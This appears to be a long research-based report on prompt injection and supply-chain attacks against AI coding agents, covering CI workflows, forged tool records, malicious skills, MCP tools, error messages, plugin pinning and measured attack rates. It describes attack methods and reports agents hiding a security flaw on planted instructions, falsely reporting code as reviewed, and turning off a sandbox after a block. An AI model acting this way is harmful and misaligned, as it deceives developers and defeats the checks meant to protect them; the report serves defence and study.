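GitHub's own rules can also stop an attack that otherwise works. A Claude model suggested hiding instructions in the error message of a failing test, which a repair agent would later read. This worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account, and the agent moved a release label to unreviewed code. When the attack came from an outsider's fork, the workflow never started because GitHub omitted information that the workflow checked before running. The researchers dropped the attack from their results.

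### What the defences stop and what they cost

Isbarov and colleagues tested several defences against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request. They also gave the agents five ordinary review tasks to see whether each defence stopped them from doing useful work:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 | Everything |
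| Don't save the token at checkout | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 | Manipulated reviews, theft of the Gemini key, the billing attack |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 | Manipulated reviews, the billing attack |
| Remove Markdown files from the checkout | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 | Both attacks in pull-request text, the billing attack |
| Let the agent comment but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 | Everything, though the agent can't merge the code itself |
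| Cheap combination: no saved token, restricted tools, no Markdown files | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 | One manipulated review, the billing attack |
| Run only for trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 | Nothing in this test |
| Cheap combination plus trusted authors | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 | Nothing in this test |

Not saving the token is the easiest choice because it takes one line in the workflow and didn't stop any of the ordinary tasks. Restricting tools stopped the credential thefts, which relied on shell commands, but one legitimate task also needed those commands.

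Removing Markdown files works because CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and GEMINI.md are all Markdown. It also removes legitimate documentation, and it may not work for long. Gemini CLI can load custom commands from another type of file, and Anthropic's component supports custom tools written in two programming languages. The researchers didn't test whether attackers could use these, but a Markdown filter would miss them. A safer rule would exclude every file that configures the agent from an untrusted checkout, although the list of such files grows as vendors add features.

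GitHub's new checkout step should also help here. If it doesn't fetch a fork's code under `pull_request_target`, the fork's instruction file doesn't reach the runner that way either.

The trusted-author filter stopped all nine attacks because they all came from outsiders, whose work it refuses to review. However, open-source projects often use an automatic reviewer to check outsiders' work. The filter also doesn't protect against a malicious instruction file that a maintainer has already merged. GitHub (2026) now offers a version of this filter that applies to the whole workflow, with rules on which users, roles and apps may trigger it.

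Projects can instead require a maintainer to approve each run that an outside contributor triggers before it starts. If the maintainer withholds approval, the agent never reads the attack. But a maintainer who approves a run without reading the pull request closely exposes the agent to the same attacks.

### Why a manipulated review is harder to prevent than a stolen token

Four of the nine attacks were meant to make the reviewer miss a flaw. In one, the pull request added a security module that took slightly longer to compare tokens when more of a guessed token was correct, so an attacker could work out a secret token by timing many guesses. The pull request also added a CLAUDE.md file with instructions not to flag such comparisons and a claim that a separate security team checked them. Claude followed the instructions and described the comparison as handled appropriately. When the researchers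 removed the file, Claude reported the flaw.

A project can protect a token by keeping it off the runner or blocking the commands that would read it. Restricting the agent's tools doesn't prevent a manipulated review, because the attack requires no stolen secret or forbidden command. The agent reads the code and posts a comment, as it is supposed to, but the comment leaves something out.

The omission is also hard to detect. GitInject could find a leaked token by searching the repository's comments, but no simple search can show that the agent left out a warning it should have written. The researchers used another model to judge the reviews and then checked every verdict themselves. A maintainer would have to review the code independently to notice the missing warning.

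If the agent cannot merge code, a person makes the final decision, but that person may rely on the misleading review. The automatic review is then of little use as a security check on a stranger's code, although it may still catch honest mistakes.

### Forging the agent's records

An attacker can also make an agent approve bad code without giving it any instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI.

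In one example, a developer asks the agent to review a pull request and merge it if the code is safe. The agent normally reads the description first and then makes a second tool call to fetch the code. The attacker writes a description that imitates the record of that second call, with a harmless-looking change as the result. The model treats the fake record as real and approves the pull request without fetching the actual code. The agent then merges the real change, which is malicious.

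By default, all three agents ask the user before running a merge command. This didn't reliably protect the user, because the agent reported that it had reviewed the code and found it safe. The user could discover the attack by opening the pull request, but that would mean reviewing the code by hand.

The same method can forge an author's name. A cautious developer might tell an agent to apply only a fix that a maintainer recommended in an issue. Choi and colleagues posted a comment containing what looked like a second comment, in which a maintainer gave a command to run. The agents took the command to be the maintainer's and proposed to run it.

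The difference from ordinary prompt injection can be written in a simplified version of the researchers' notation. Let *I* be the instructions, *T* the trusted data, such as authors' names and records of tool calls, and *U* the untrusted data, such as the text of a comment. The attacker adds *A* to *U*. In ordinary prompt injection, the model *f* behaves as if *A* were part of the instructions:

*f*(*I*, *T*, *U* ⊕ *A*) ≈ *f*(*I* ⊕ *A*, *T*, *U*)

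In agent data injection, it behaves as if *A* were part of the trusted data:

*f*(*I*, *T*, *U* ⊕ *A*) ≈ *f*(*I*, *T* ⊕ *A*, *U*)

A model could therefore refuse every instruction in a stranger's text and still be vulnerable. Ordinary software avoids this kind of forgery by marking any punctuation in a user's text so that a program won't mistake it for the structure of the data. Language models are less exact in separating text from structure. In tests on six models, fake entries in JSON, a common data format, fooled the models 31.3 to 43.3% of the time, even though a normal program would have read them as plain text.

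Choi and colleagues also tested the attack on an agent running GPT-5.2 in an adapted version of AgentDojo, using simulated office tasks such as handling email and bank payments. Without added defences, ordinary injected instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time, while forged data succeeded 49.1% of the time. These rates don't measure how often the attack would work in code review, but they show that a model that resists almost all injected instructions can still often fail to recognise forged data.

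Most of the defences tested were designed to stop injected instructions, and a filter that looks for such instructions caught none of the 108 forgeries. Only a strict system that tracks where each piece of data came from stopped them all, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%. With unpredictable tags added to the names of data fields, the agent still completed 83.3% of tasks, but 28.7% of the attacks succeeded. The tags also can't protect text without named fields, such as Markdown.

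## Prompt injection against coding agents on a developer's machine

A coding agent on a developer's laptop usually starts only when its user asks for something, whereas a triage bot starts whenever a stranger opens an issue. An attacker therefore has to plant text where the coding agent is likely to find it, and wait. The attacker also has more to gain, because the agent normally shares the developer's access to private repositories, servers, cloud accounts and the internet. GitHub withholds secrets from some jobs that handle outsiders' pull requests, but a laptop has no equivalent rule for files from outsiders.

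Some developers read each command the agent proposes before approving it, while others let it work through a long task alone.

### Documentation in a cloned repository

A developer who wants to try a project clones its repository, copying it to their own machine, and may then ask the agent to set it up. The agent reads the README, which is full of legitimate instructions, and the attacker only has to add a malicious one.

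In July 2026, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, showed that even a security review can trigger such an attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* describes an open-source library whose documentation presents one of its scripts as a normal part of security checks. When a user asked an agent to review the library, the agent ran the script, which launched a malicious program on the user's machine. This worked on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on Codex with GPT-5.5. Both agents were in a mode that runs a command without the user's approval when an automatic check judges it safe. The demonstration was a proof of concept and doesn't show how often the attack would work.

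The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026) describes an attack that the security company Wiz demonstrated without a malicious program. Wiz's test repository contained a symbolic link, a file that redirects anything written to it to another file. The README contained an instruction for the agent to add a line to what looked like a settings file, but the link led to the list of keys accepted for logging in to the computer, and the line was the attacker's key.

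Wiz found this weakness in six coding assistants. Some asked the user to approve the edit but named only the harmless-looking file. In Claude Code, the model had already resolved a link's target, but the approval box didn't show it.

Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed their products. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the reports but had no fix when Wiz published its findings in July. Anthropic replied that the case was "outside our threat model" because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit. Claude Code now warns about such links, and Anthropic says it added the warning before Wiz's report.

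### Instruction files copied from templates

Developers often copy instruction files for coding agents from public collections to avoid writing their own. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when an attacker has added malicious instructions to such a file. The paper's test program, AIShellJack, contains 314 of these instructions, based on 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The program put each instruction in a file of coding rules, opened it alongside a real project and asked the agent to reorganise the code.

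The researchers tested Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, on five projects. When Cursor selected the model automatically, the agent ran the attacker's commands in 66.9 to 84.1% of tests, depending on the project. They counted partial matches as successes, but in a sample they checked by hand, about 90% of the successful attacks completed the whole malicious action.

They also compared Cursor with GitHub Copilot on one project, using the same models. Claude 4 Sonnet ran the commands in 69.1% of tests in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 76.8% and 41.1%. The harness therefore had a large effect on how often the models ran the commands.

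These results are from mid-2025, and the models are now several generations old. The researchers ran each test only once. They also set both editors to run commands without asking, so the rates don't apply to a developer who checks each command. Newer models may resist prompt injection better, as two did in Isbarov and colleagues' CI/CD tests.

The attack's wording mattered more than the developer's request. In a smaller test with 20 attacks, 15 to 19 succeeded for each of five developer requests. But of two versions with less text presenting the command as a necessary part of the job, one succeeded only once and the other never did.

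### Skills from a public marketplace

A skill is a package of written guidance, often with example code and scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task, such as editing presentations. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) notes that one public marketplace offers more than 631,000 skills without requiring a security review.

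Qu and colleagues hid malicious lines in the skills' code examples and configuration templates. A model often copies examples from documentation into the code it writes, and the agent may then run that code. The attack needs no instruction that the model might flag as suspicious.

The researchers wrote 81 malicious skills by hand and used a model to expand the set to 1,070. They tested all of them on eight combinations of agent and model, giving the agent a routine task each time. The agents wrote or ran the malicious code in 11.6 to 33.5% of tests, and ran it in 2.3 to 27.1%. Code that an agent writes but doesn't run can still do harm later if the developer keeps it.

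Against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, explicit instructions to run the malicious code failed every time, while the hidden examples worked in 2.3% of tests. The researchers also ran three models in both Claude Code, which adds its own permission checks, and OpenHands, an open-source agent that relied on the model's caution:

| Model | Malicious code ran in Claude Code | Malicious code ran in OpenHands |
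|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2.3% | 10.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 2.4% | 27.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13.3% | at least 25.5% |

The last figure is a minimum because 64.5% of those runs ended in technical errors.

Qu and colleagues argue that the harness's protections are nearly redundant for a model with strong safety training, such as Sonnet. Only five of the skills that Sonnet refused in Claude Code ran in OpenHands. But the total number of skills that ran rose from 25 in Claude Code to 115 in OpenHands, so Claude Code's checks were probably stopping Sonnet from running malicious code it had already written.

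Of the 25 skills that Sonnet ran in Claude Code, 18 changed configuration files or settings for installing software. One configured Python's package installer to search an attacker's server as well as the usual registry, and all three models ran it. Later installations could fetch poisoned packages, even after the agent's session had ended. Codex's sandbox allowed similar changes because projects often contain such files for legitimate reasons.

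The agents' developers confirmed four of the problems the researchers reported and fixed two. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Code treats a skill's content as instructions without a separate permission prompt. OpenHands added a warning that content from a repository is untrusted. The model then refused all three attacks that had previously worked.

The tests began with the malicious skill already loaded, so they don't show how often developers would install one. Success rates vary greatly between studies. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Yang and colleagues achieved success rates of 95.5 to 96.1% on Gemini CLI, whereas Qu and colleagues' malicious code ran in only 4.2% of tests there. The studies used different skills, and neither figure is a general success rate for Gemini CLI.

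### Tools connected through the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, such as a database or a GitHub account. A program called an MCP server offers the tools and describes what each one does. The harness puts these descriptions in the model's context.

An attacker who publishes a server can put instructions in a tool's description. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), a review of 78 studies, describes a demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs. The description of a data-fetching tool contained instructions for the agent to read the user's Amazon credentials and include them when it called the tool. A server can also change its behaviour after the user has approved it.

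A benign server can also pass on an attack, because its tools return text that other people wrote. In one case in the review, an attacker planted instructions in a GitHub issue that a developer's agent read through MCP. The agent's token also covered private repositories, so the agent could copy private data into a pull request. The Hacker News (2025) reported a similar flaw in Cursor that let text fetched through MCP trigger commands with the developer's permissions. Cursor fixed it in July 2025.

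Planted text can also weaken an agent's protections against later attacks. Maloyan and Namiot describe a flaw through which an instruction in an issue or code comment could make Copilot edit its own settings and turn off approval prompts. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025.

The review is useful as a catalogue of attacks, but it includes no new experiments and misreports some results. It gives AIShellJack's success rates as 84% for data theft and 41% for attacks that create lasting access, but the original averages were 55.6% and 62.7%.

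### Error messages from a running program

Coding agents often debug a program by running it, reading the error and trying a fix. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who controls a service that the program uses, such as one run by another team. When the agent's request fails, the service returns an error message suggesting a fix that serves the attacker.

Fu and colleagues built a small to-do application in four programming languages and tested five models on ten attacks. The attacks included stealing a login key, installing an untrusted package and trapping the agent in a costly loop of retries. All the keys were fake. They ran each combination of language, model and attack 15 times, and the attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials (94.8%).

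Those trials used mini-swe-agent, a simple research harness. The attacks succeeded less often against commercial agents, 61.3% of the time against Codex and 58.7% against Claude Code. In these tests, the default settings let both agents run the commands without a person's approval.

The researchers also put the same malicious text in three places. GPT-5.4-mini followed it 8.9% of the time in a static debugging file, 35.6% in a log and 93.3% in an error message returned in response to the agent's action. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 2.2%, 57.8% and 97.8%. A test that only plants instructions in files could therefore make an agent look much safer than it is.

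General security warnings in the prompt gave little protection. Explicit bans on certain operations stopped many attacks but also made the agents refuse legitimate work.

Some attackers can send false errors to a service that a developer's program uses, even though they don't control the service. The security company Tenet planted fake reports in Sentry, a service that collects errors from running programs, and coding agents that read the reports ran Tenet's code. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, this happened even when the agents had instructions to ignore untrusted data. Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible". It added a filter that blocks one specific piece of text.

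### Plugins that differ from the reviewed version

A plugin is an add-on for an agent and may contain skills, tool connections and code. A marketplace can stop a plugin from changing after review by pinning it to a commit, a saved snapshot of the plugin's repository with a unique identifier. The agent should then install only that snapshot.

In September 2026, *Plugin4Shell*, by the security company AIR, disclosed a missing check in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The agents requested a pinned commit from Git, the program that manages a repository's history, but didn't check that Git had supplied that commit.

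*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains why that assumption was unsafe. Git allows a branch, a named line of development, to have the same name as a commit's identifier, and may then use the branch instead of the commit. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could then substitute different code while the agent reported installing the reviewed version. Gemini CLI had a different flaw with the same result.

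Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so the user might not have to do anything for an attack to succeed. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that malicious code could arrive when the marketplace pinned a newer version. Training models to resist prompt injection wouldn't prevent this, because the harness installs the wrong code without involving the model.

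The attacker would still need control of the plugin's repository. AIR says such takeovers are realistic, citing its earlier finding that 925 skills in use had been hijacked, affecting 134,000 agents. AIR sells protection against malicious add-ons, so it benefits from concern about them. GitHub rejects branch names that look like commit identifiers, so the attack on Claude Code, Codex and Copilot works only for plugins hosted elsewhere.

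Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) and IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* describe the vendors' responses:

| Agent | Response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179 in June 2026, but the release notes didn't mention the fix |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0, and AIR confirmed the fix in August |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix when AIR published; GitHub said that it blocks the necessary branch names, but AIR pointed out that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts |
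| Gemini CLI | Google won't fix it because it is retiring the product, and directs users to its newer agent, Antigravity |

### What an agent adds to an old danger

AIShellJack, CARI and the study of malicious skills didn't test developers working without agents, so they can't show how many additional attacks succeed because of agents. Running a stranger's setup script was dangerous long before coding agents existed. A developer who would have run the script anyway may be no worse off with an agent, and a cautious model might refuse a script that a hurried person would run.

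Agents make some previously safe activities dangerous. A developer could once read a README or an error report without running anything. Reviewing a library's code before using it was a sensible precaution, but in the AI Now demonstration, the review itself led to the attack. A developer who asks an agent to fix a reported error hasn't necessarily decided to trust whoever sent the report.

Vendors disagree about how much responsibility the user should bear. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* reports that Wiz considers it an open question whether a tool should protect users from a deceptive project. Anthropic's answer relies on the user's decision to trust the folder, but that decision covers files the user may never have read.

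Anthropic and Microsoft gave a similar answer after Forever Security found flaws in the browsers built into their coding tools. Forever's Gal Weizman told Help Net Security that an agent is unusable in an untrusted folder, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'" (*Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, 2026).

An agent may also keep trying after a security measure stops it. In one of Forever's tests, a web page contained a hidden command, and Cursor's agent asked the user to approve it. When the sandbox blocked the approved command, the agent turned off the sandbox and tried again, although nothing on the page told it to. A setup script would get around a sandbox only if its author had written code to do so. Cursor fixed the flaw in October 2026.

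## How often prompt injection occurs and how often it succeeds

In experiments so far, agents followed planted instructions from 0% to 98% of the time, depending on the attack, the model and the harness. But researchers chose those attacks, so the results don't show how often real attackers attempt prompt injection. The danger to a project depends on how many injections its agents read, how often the agents follow them, and how often following them causes harm.

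### Counting hidden instructions on GitHub

Nakibly and Babo measured how often prompt injection occurs on GitHub. They searched for text hidden in HTML comments in every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026, about 95 million items. They also searched about 48 million older items and comments from an archive of GitHub activity.

They also searched one month of GitHub text for 3,721 phrases typical of prompt injection. After they removed the output of review tools and text by repository owners, 123 matches remained, of which 116 were false positives. Many were ordinary English that happened to match, and others came from people reporting, discussing or testing for prompt injection, which is a common topic on GitHub. A keyword search also misses attacks in unexpected wording or other languages.

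Searching for hidden text avoided this problem but produced 4.9 million items. A fast model flagged 34,448 of them as possible injections, and a stronger model kept 13,141. In 60% of these, all the hidden text came from the project's own templates. GitHub copies a template into each new issue or pull request, so its hidden notes look as if the contributor wrote them. The researchers reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand and confirmed 2,281, or about 16 per million items scanned:

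| Purpose of the hidden text | Items | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directing the project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% | An agent claims an issue so that other agents skip it |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | 16% | A request for reviews in Japanese |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 | 15% | A note telling agents to leave one section for a person |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | 2% | A request to reveal the workflow's credentials |

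The models alone would have greatly overcounted attacks. They labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but only 32 of those were real, and they put another 11 real attacks in the wrong category.

Projects direct their agents this way because agents can share notes in a comment thread. When several agents work through the same list of issues, hidden comments can record which agent has taken which issue. The rate of such notes in new issues and pull requests rose fivefold between June and September, while attacks showed no clear trend.

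In ten projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 notes that record an approval, readiness to merge or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment can type a fake note. Nakibly and Babo saw no attack that copied a project's real notes, and they didn't test whether the agents check who wrote a note before acting on it.

### Who the attackers targeted

The 43 attacks amount to about one in 3.3 million items. Twenty-four of the attacks were aimed at an agent that the maintainers ran, usually a triage agent. The most common goal was to steal credentials (19 attacks). Another 16 tried to make the agent do some other job for the attacker, and 8 tried to obtain a false label or verdict. In one case, the owner of a small Discord game had a coding agent build features that players requested. One player's request included a hidden instruction to make the new command award that player a million points whenever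 anyone used it, and to keep this secret during review.

Some of the 43 were probably not the work of criminals. One account filed 11 in its own repositories on a single day, asking any agent that picked one up to star and follow the account's projects. Six others sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an attack ran. Nakibly and Babo counted these six because the services can also receive real secrets.

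The true number of attacks is higher because the count leaves out instructions in visible text, code, commit messages and instruction files. It also covers only a small part of GitHub's comments, because the archive is incomplete.

### Injections on the web and interest among criminals

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 12,075 injections, about 10 per million. Results from two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387. The study relied on keywords, however, and manual checks confirmed about half of the matches.

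Site owners wrote nearly four in five of these injections, which usually targeted programs that collect web pages for AI systems. The most common template tells the model to return random numbers. Thousands of others forbid the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, or try to make an AI visitor identify itself. Only 13 try to extract secrets or a system's hidden instructions.

Google ran a similar scan and found mostly pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. Malicious examples increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but they were still crude. The security company Forcepoint found a page with complete instructions for an agent to make a PayPal payment. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that neither company found a sophisticated coordinated campaign. However, Forcepoint saw the same templates on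 several sites and suspected organised tooling.

Criminals can now buy software that puts injections into emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month, according to Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*. Proofpoint, a security company, suspects that criminals haven't adopted these tools widely because tricking people still works well. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports that mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP on 16 criminal forums rose 67% between February and August 2026. That figure combines the three topics, so mentions of injection alone may have risen more or less.

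### How often models obey

Most injections on the web don't work. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of them by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. The models followed the injected instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The highest rate, 8%, came from small models reading plain text, which didn't show that the page hid the instruction from human readers.

Skilled attackers succeed more often. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded (3.2%). In most scenarios, an attempt counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all models, the rate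 was 2.5% in coding scenarios and 4.8% in scenarios where agents used other tools.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. That bound may be too low for an unattended workflow, where nobody reads the final answer and the attacker has less need to conceal anything. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the rules on concealment.

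*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested an agent called OpenClaw with five models on a real virtual machine with working email, chat and cryptocurrency accounts. Between 10.7% and 29.6% of the 169 attacks succeeded, depending on the model. All 15 attacks through group chats worked on every model, because the agent trusted instructions from any member of the group. These made up 15 of the 18 successes on the model with the lowest rate, and excluding them would lower the range to roughly 2% to 23%. Attacks through links to malicious code repositories also often worked, but the test included only four such attacks.

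### Replaying the GitHub attacks

Nakibly and Babo also tested the 43 attacks they had found. They gave each issue or pull request to five models with simulated tools, so no command ran. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast OpenAI model, carried out all or part of eight attacks (19%). GPT-5.6 Terra and three Claude models carried out none. Luna also carried out none once the researchers removed the HTML comments.

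Seven of the eight successes were against triage agents. Luna followed the injected instructions in four of the eight attacks meant to produce a false label or verdict, but in only four of the 19 meant to obtain credentials. The successes against triage agents are a concern because a small, fast model is a natural choice for an agent that has to read every new issue.

Resisting the injection sometimes meant not completing the task. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer for 22 of the 43 items, which would have left those issues unlabelled. It still failed to answer six of those 22 after the researchers removed the hidden text.

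In the replay, the researchers tested each model once on each attack, using their own prompts rather than those of the targeted projects. None of the 43 attempts succeeded, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence.

### Figures from model developers

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's results from August 2026. For Anthropic's models, Digital Applied (2026) gives the coding results and VentureBeat the browser results:

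| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection, several settings | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Indirect injection, several settings | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Indirect injection, several settings | 2.94% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Adaptive attacks on a coding agent | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive attacks on a coding agent | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent, safeguards off | 31.5% |
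| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent, safeguards on | 0.5% |

Models seem to be getting harder to hijack. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran the public competition. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's results in the table aren't comparable, because the companies used different attacks and settings. Even a ranking of one company's models may not hold in other tests. Luna was the most resistant of the three GPT-5.6 models in OpenAI's tests, but it was the only model to obey any of the real GitHub attacks.

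### Why a low success rate can still matter

The earlier example, in which 100 attempts at 1% each gave a 63% chance of success, follows from a general formula. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
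|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

At 0.5%, the lowest success rate in the competition, an attacker would need about 140 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. A maintainer might notice that many issues and block the account.

Real attempts are often not independent. Sending the same text to the same agent again may add very little, since each GitInject attack on GitHub either worked in all five runs with a given model or failed in all five. Targets also differ in how vulnerable they are. If every attack works on one workflow in ten and no attack works on the other nine, an attacker who picks a workflow at random has a 10% chance of success, however many times they attack it. Applying the formula to the 10% average success rate would wrongly predict near-certain success after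 100 attempts on any one workflow.

Superalign reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, attacks on an agent that controls a computer's screen succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%, so some situations were evidently much harder to attack than others. In the same series of tests, all 200 attempts failed against a coding agent with restricted tools.

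Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *pikit* a similar pattern in earlier tests of coding agents, where most combinations of attack and file type never worked and a few accounted for nearly all the successes. An average over all combinations can therefore make an agent look safe even when attacks through one type of file reliably succeed.

Attackers can also succeed more often than the formula predicts by learning from their failures. In the competition, success rates against several models rose after participants found an effective approach and reused it. One template, built on the claim that the agent was in a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models, with success rates from 44% to 81% depending on the model. An attacker who finds such a text can use it on many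 projects at once, and if it works on one project, it is likely to work on others that run the same agent.

### How often injection causes harm

Nobody has measured how often prompt injection causes harm. The census recorded what attackers posted but not whether any agent followed the instructions, and the replay ran no commands. Following injected instructions doesn't always do much damage. In half of Luna's eight failures, it only applied the wrong labels, but in others it tried to send details of the runner to an attacker.

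Attacks can be hard to trace to losses. The security company Zscaler found a website for a supposed Python library that contained hidden instructions for AI agents to pay a small licence fee in cryptocurrency. In a sandbox test, 4 of 26 models paid. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the attacker's real wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the site requested. The site may never have fooled an agent outside the test.

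The small number of known victims is only weak evidence of safety, because an attack can succeed without leaving a visible sign, as thousands did in the competition. Harm has happened at least once, in the unauthorised release of Cline.

### What the low number of attacks says about risk

The census is good evidence that most GitHub projects are not under constant attack from hidden text. If the example log-summarising library receives 500 issues, pull requests and comments a year, the average rate implies one attack every 6,600 years.

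But attackers don't choose projects at random. Of the 43 attacks, 19 targeted repositories owned by six companies that build AI or cloud software (Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and Elastic). Google's Gemini CLI received four between March and August 2026. GitHub numbers a repository's issues and pull requests in one sequence, and those four fell within about 7,300 numbers, so roughly one in 2,000 issues and pull requests was an attack. At that rate, the example library would face an attack about every four years. This is a crude estimate from a heavily targeted project, but the rate is more than a thousand times the average.

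The rate could also change quickly. If Proofpoint is right that criminals have had easier ways to make money, attacks are rare for reasons that have little to do with how well agents resist them. Agents can also still read most of the attack texts. In November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and intact, some in issues that maintainers had closed.

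## How poisoned open-source packages reach AI projects

A poisoned package doesn't need to manipulate a model to work, and a single release can reach thousands of machines within an hour. In March 2026, attackers poisoned the model gateway LiteLLM. Researchers later traced data stolen in that campaign to about 2,500 organisations.

Such an attack works only if the attacker publishes malicious code under a package name that people install and the code runs. The code then usually collects credentials, some of which let the attacker publish the next poisoned package.

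### How attackers publish malicious code

The simplest method, open to anyone, is to register a new package with a name that resembles a popular one and wait for people to mistype it. According to PyPI, most malware on the registry arrives in new packages, under either lookalike names or names that the attacker persuades people to install. PyPI gains 700 to 800 new projects a day and relies on outside researchers to scan them. In a newer variant called slopsquatting, the attacker registers a name that language models tend to invent.

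Dependency confusion exploits projects that install from more than one registry. If a company keeps a package on a private registry, an attacker can register the same name on PyPI with a higher version number, and a package manager that searches both may install the attacker's version. PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, had a similar problem in December 2022. Its test builds needed a package that PyTorch hosted itself. An attacker registered that name on PyPI, and users received the attacker's copy for about five days. The malicious skill that changed the settings of Python's package installer set up this kind of attack.

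These methods fail if the victim installs the right package from the right place. But an attacker with a maintainer's publishing token can put malicious code in that package. The registry accepts the upload because the token is genuine, and the code doesn't have to appear in the project's repository. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that the malicious code in LiteLLM's March releases was absent from its GitHub repository, so reviewing the source there would not have revealed it.

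An attacker can also take over the workflow that builds a project's releases. In December 2024, somebody opened pull requests on Ultralytics, an image-recognition library, from branches whose names contained commands. A workflow triggered by the risky `pull_request_target` event ran the commands, which let the attacker put a cryptocurrency miner into two releases. Two more poisoned releases followed within days, published with a token that the project hadn't revoked.

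### When the code runs

Install hooks let a malicious package run code as soon as it is installed. Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program (worm) that moved through npm in September 2025, started this way. npm has since switched hooks off by default, but attackers have other ways to run their code.

Attackers can make their code run when a Python program imports, or loads, the poisoned package. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) explains that in LiteLLM 1.82.7 the attackers put their code in the file that runs the gateway as a server, so a program that used only other parts of the library might not have triggered it. Malicious code in a May 2026 release of Mistral's official Python library also ran on import. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on that attack says LiteLLM was safe because it contacts Mistral's service directly and doesn't use the library.

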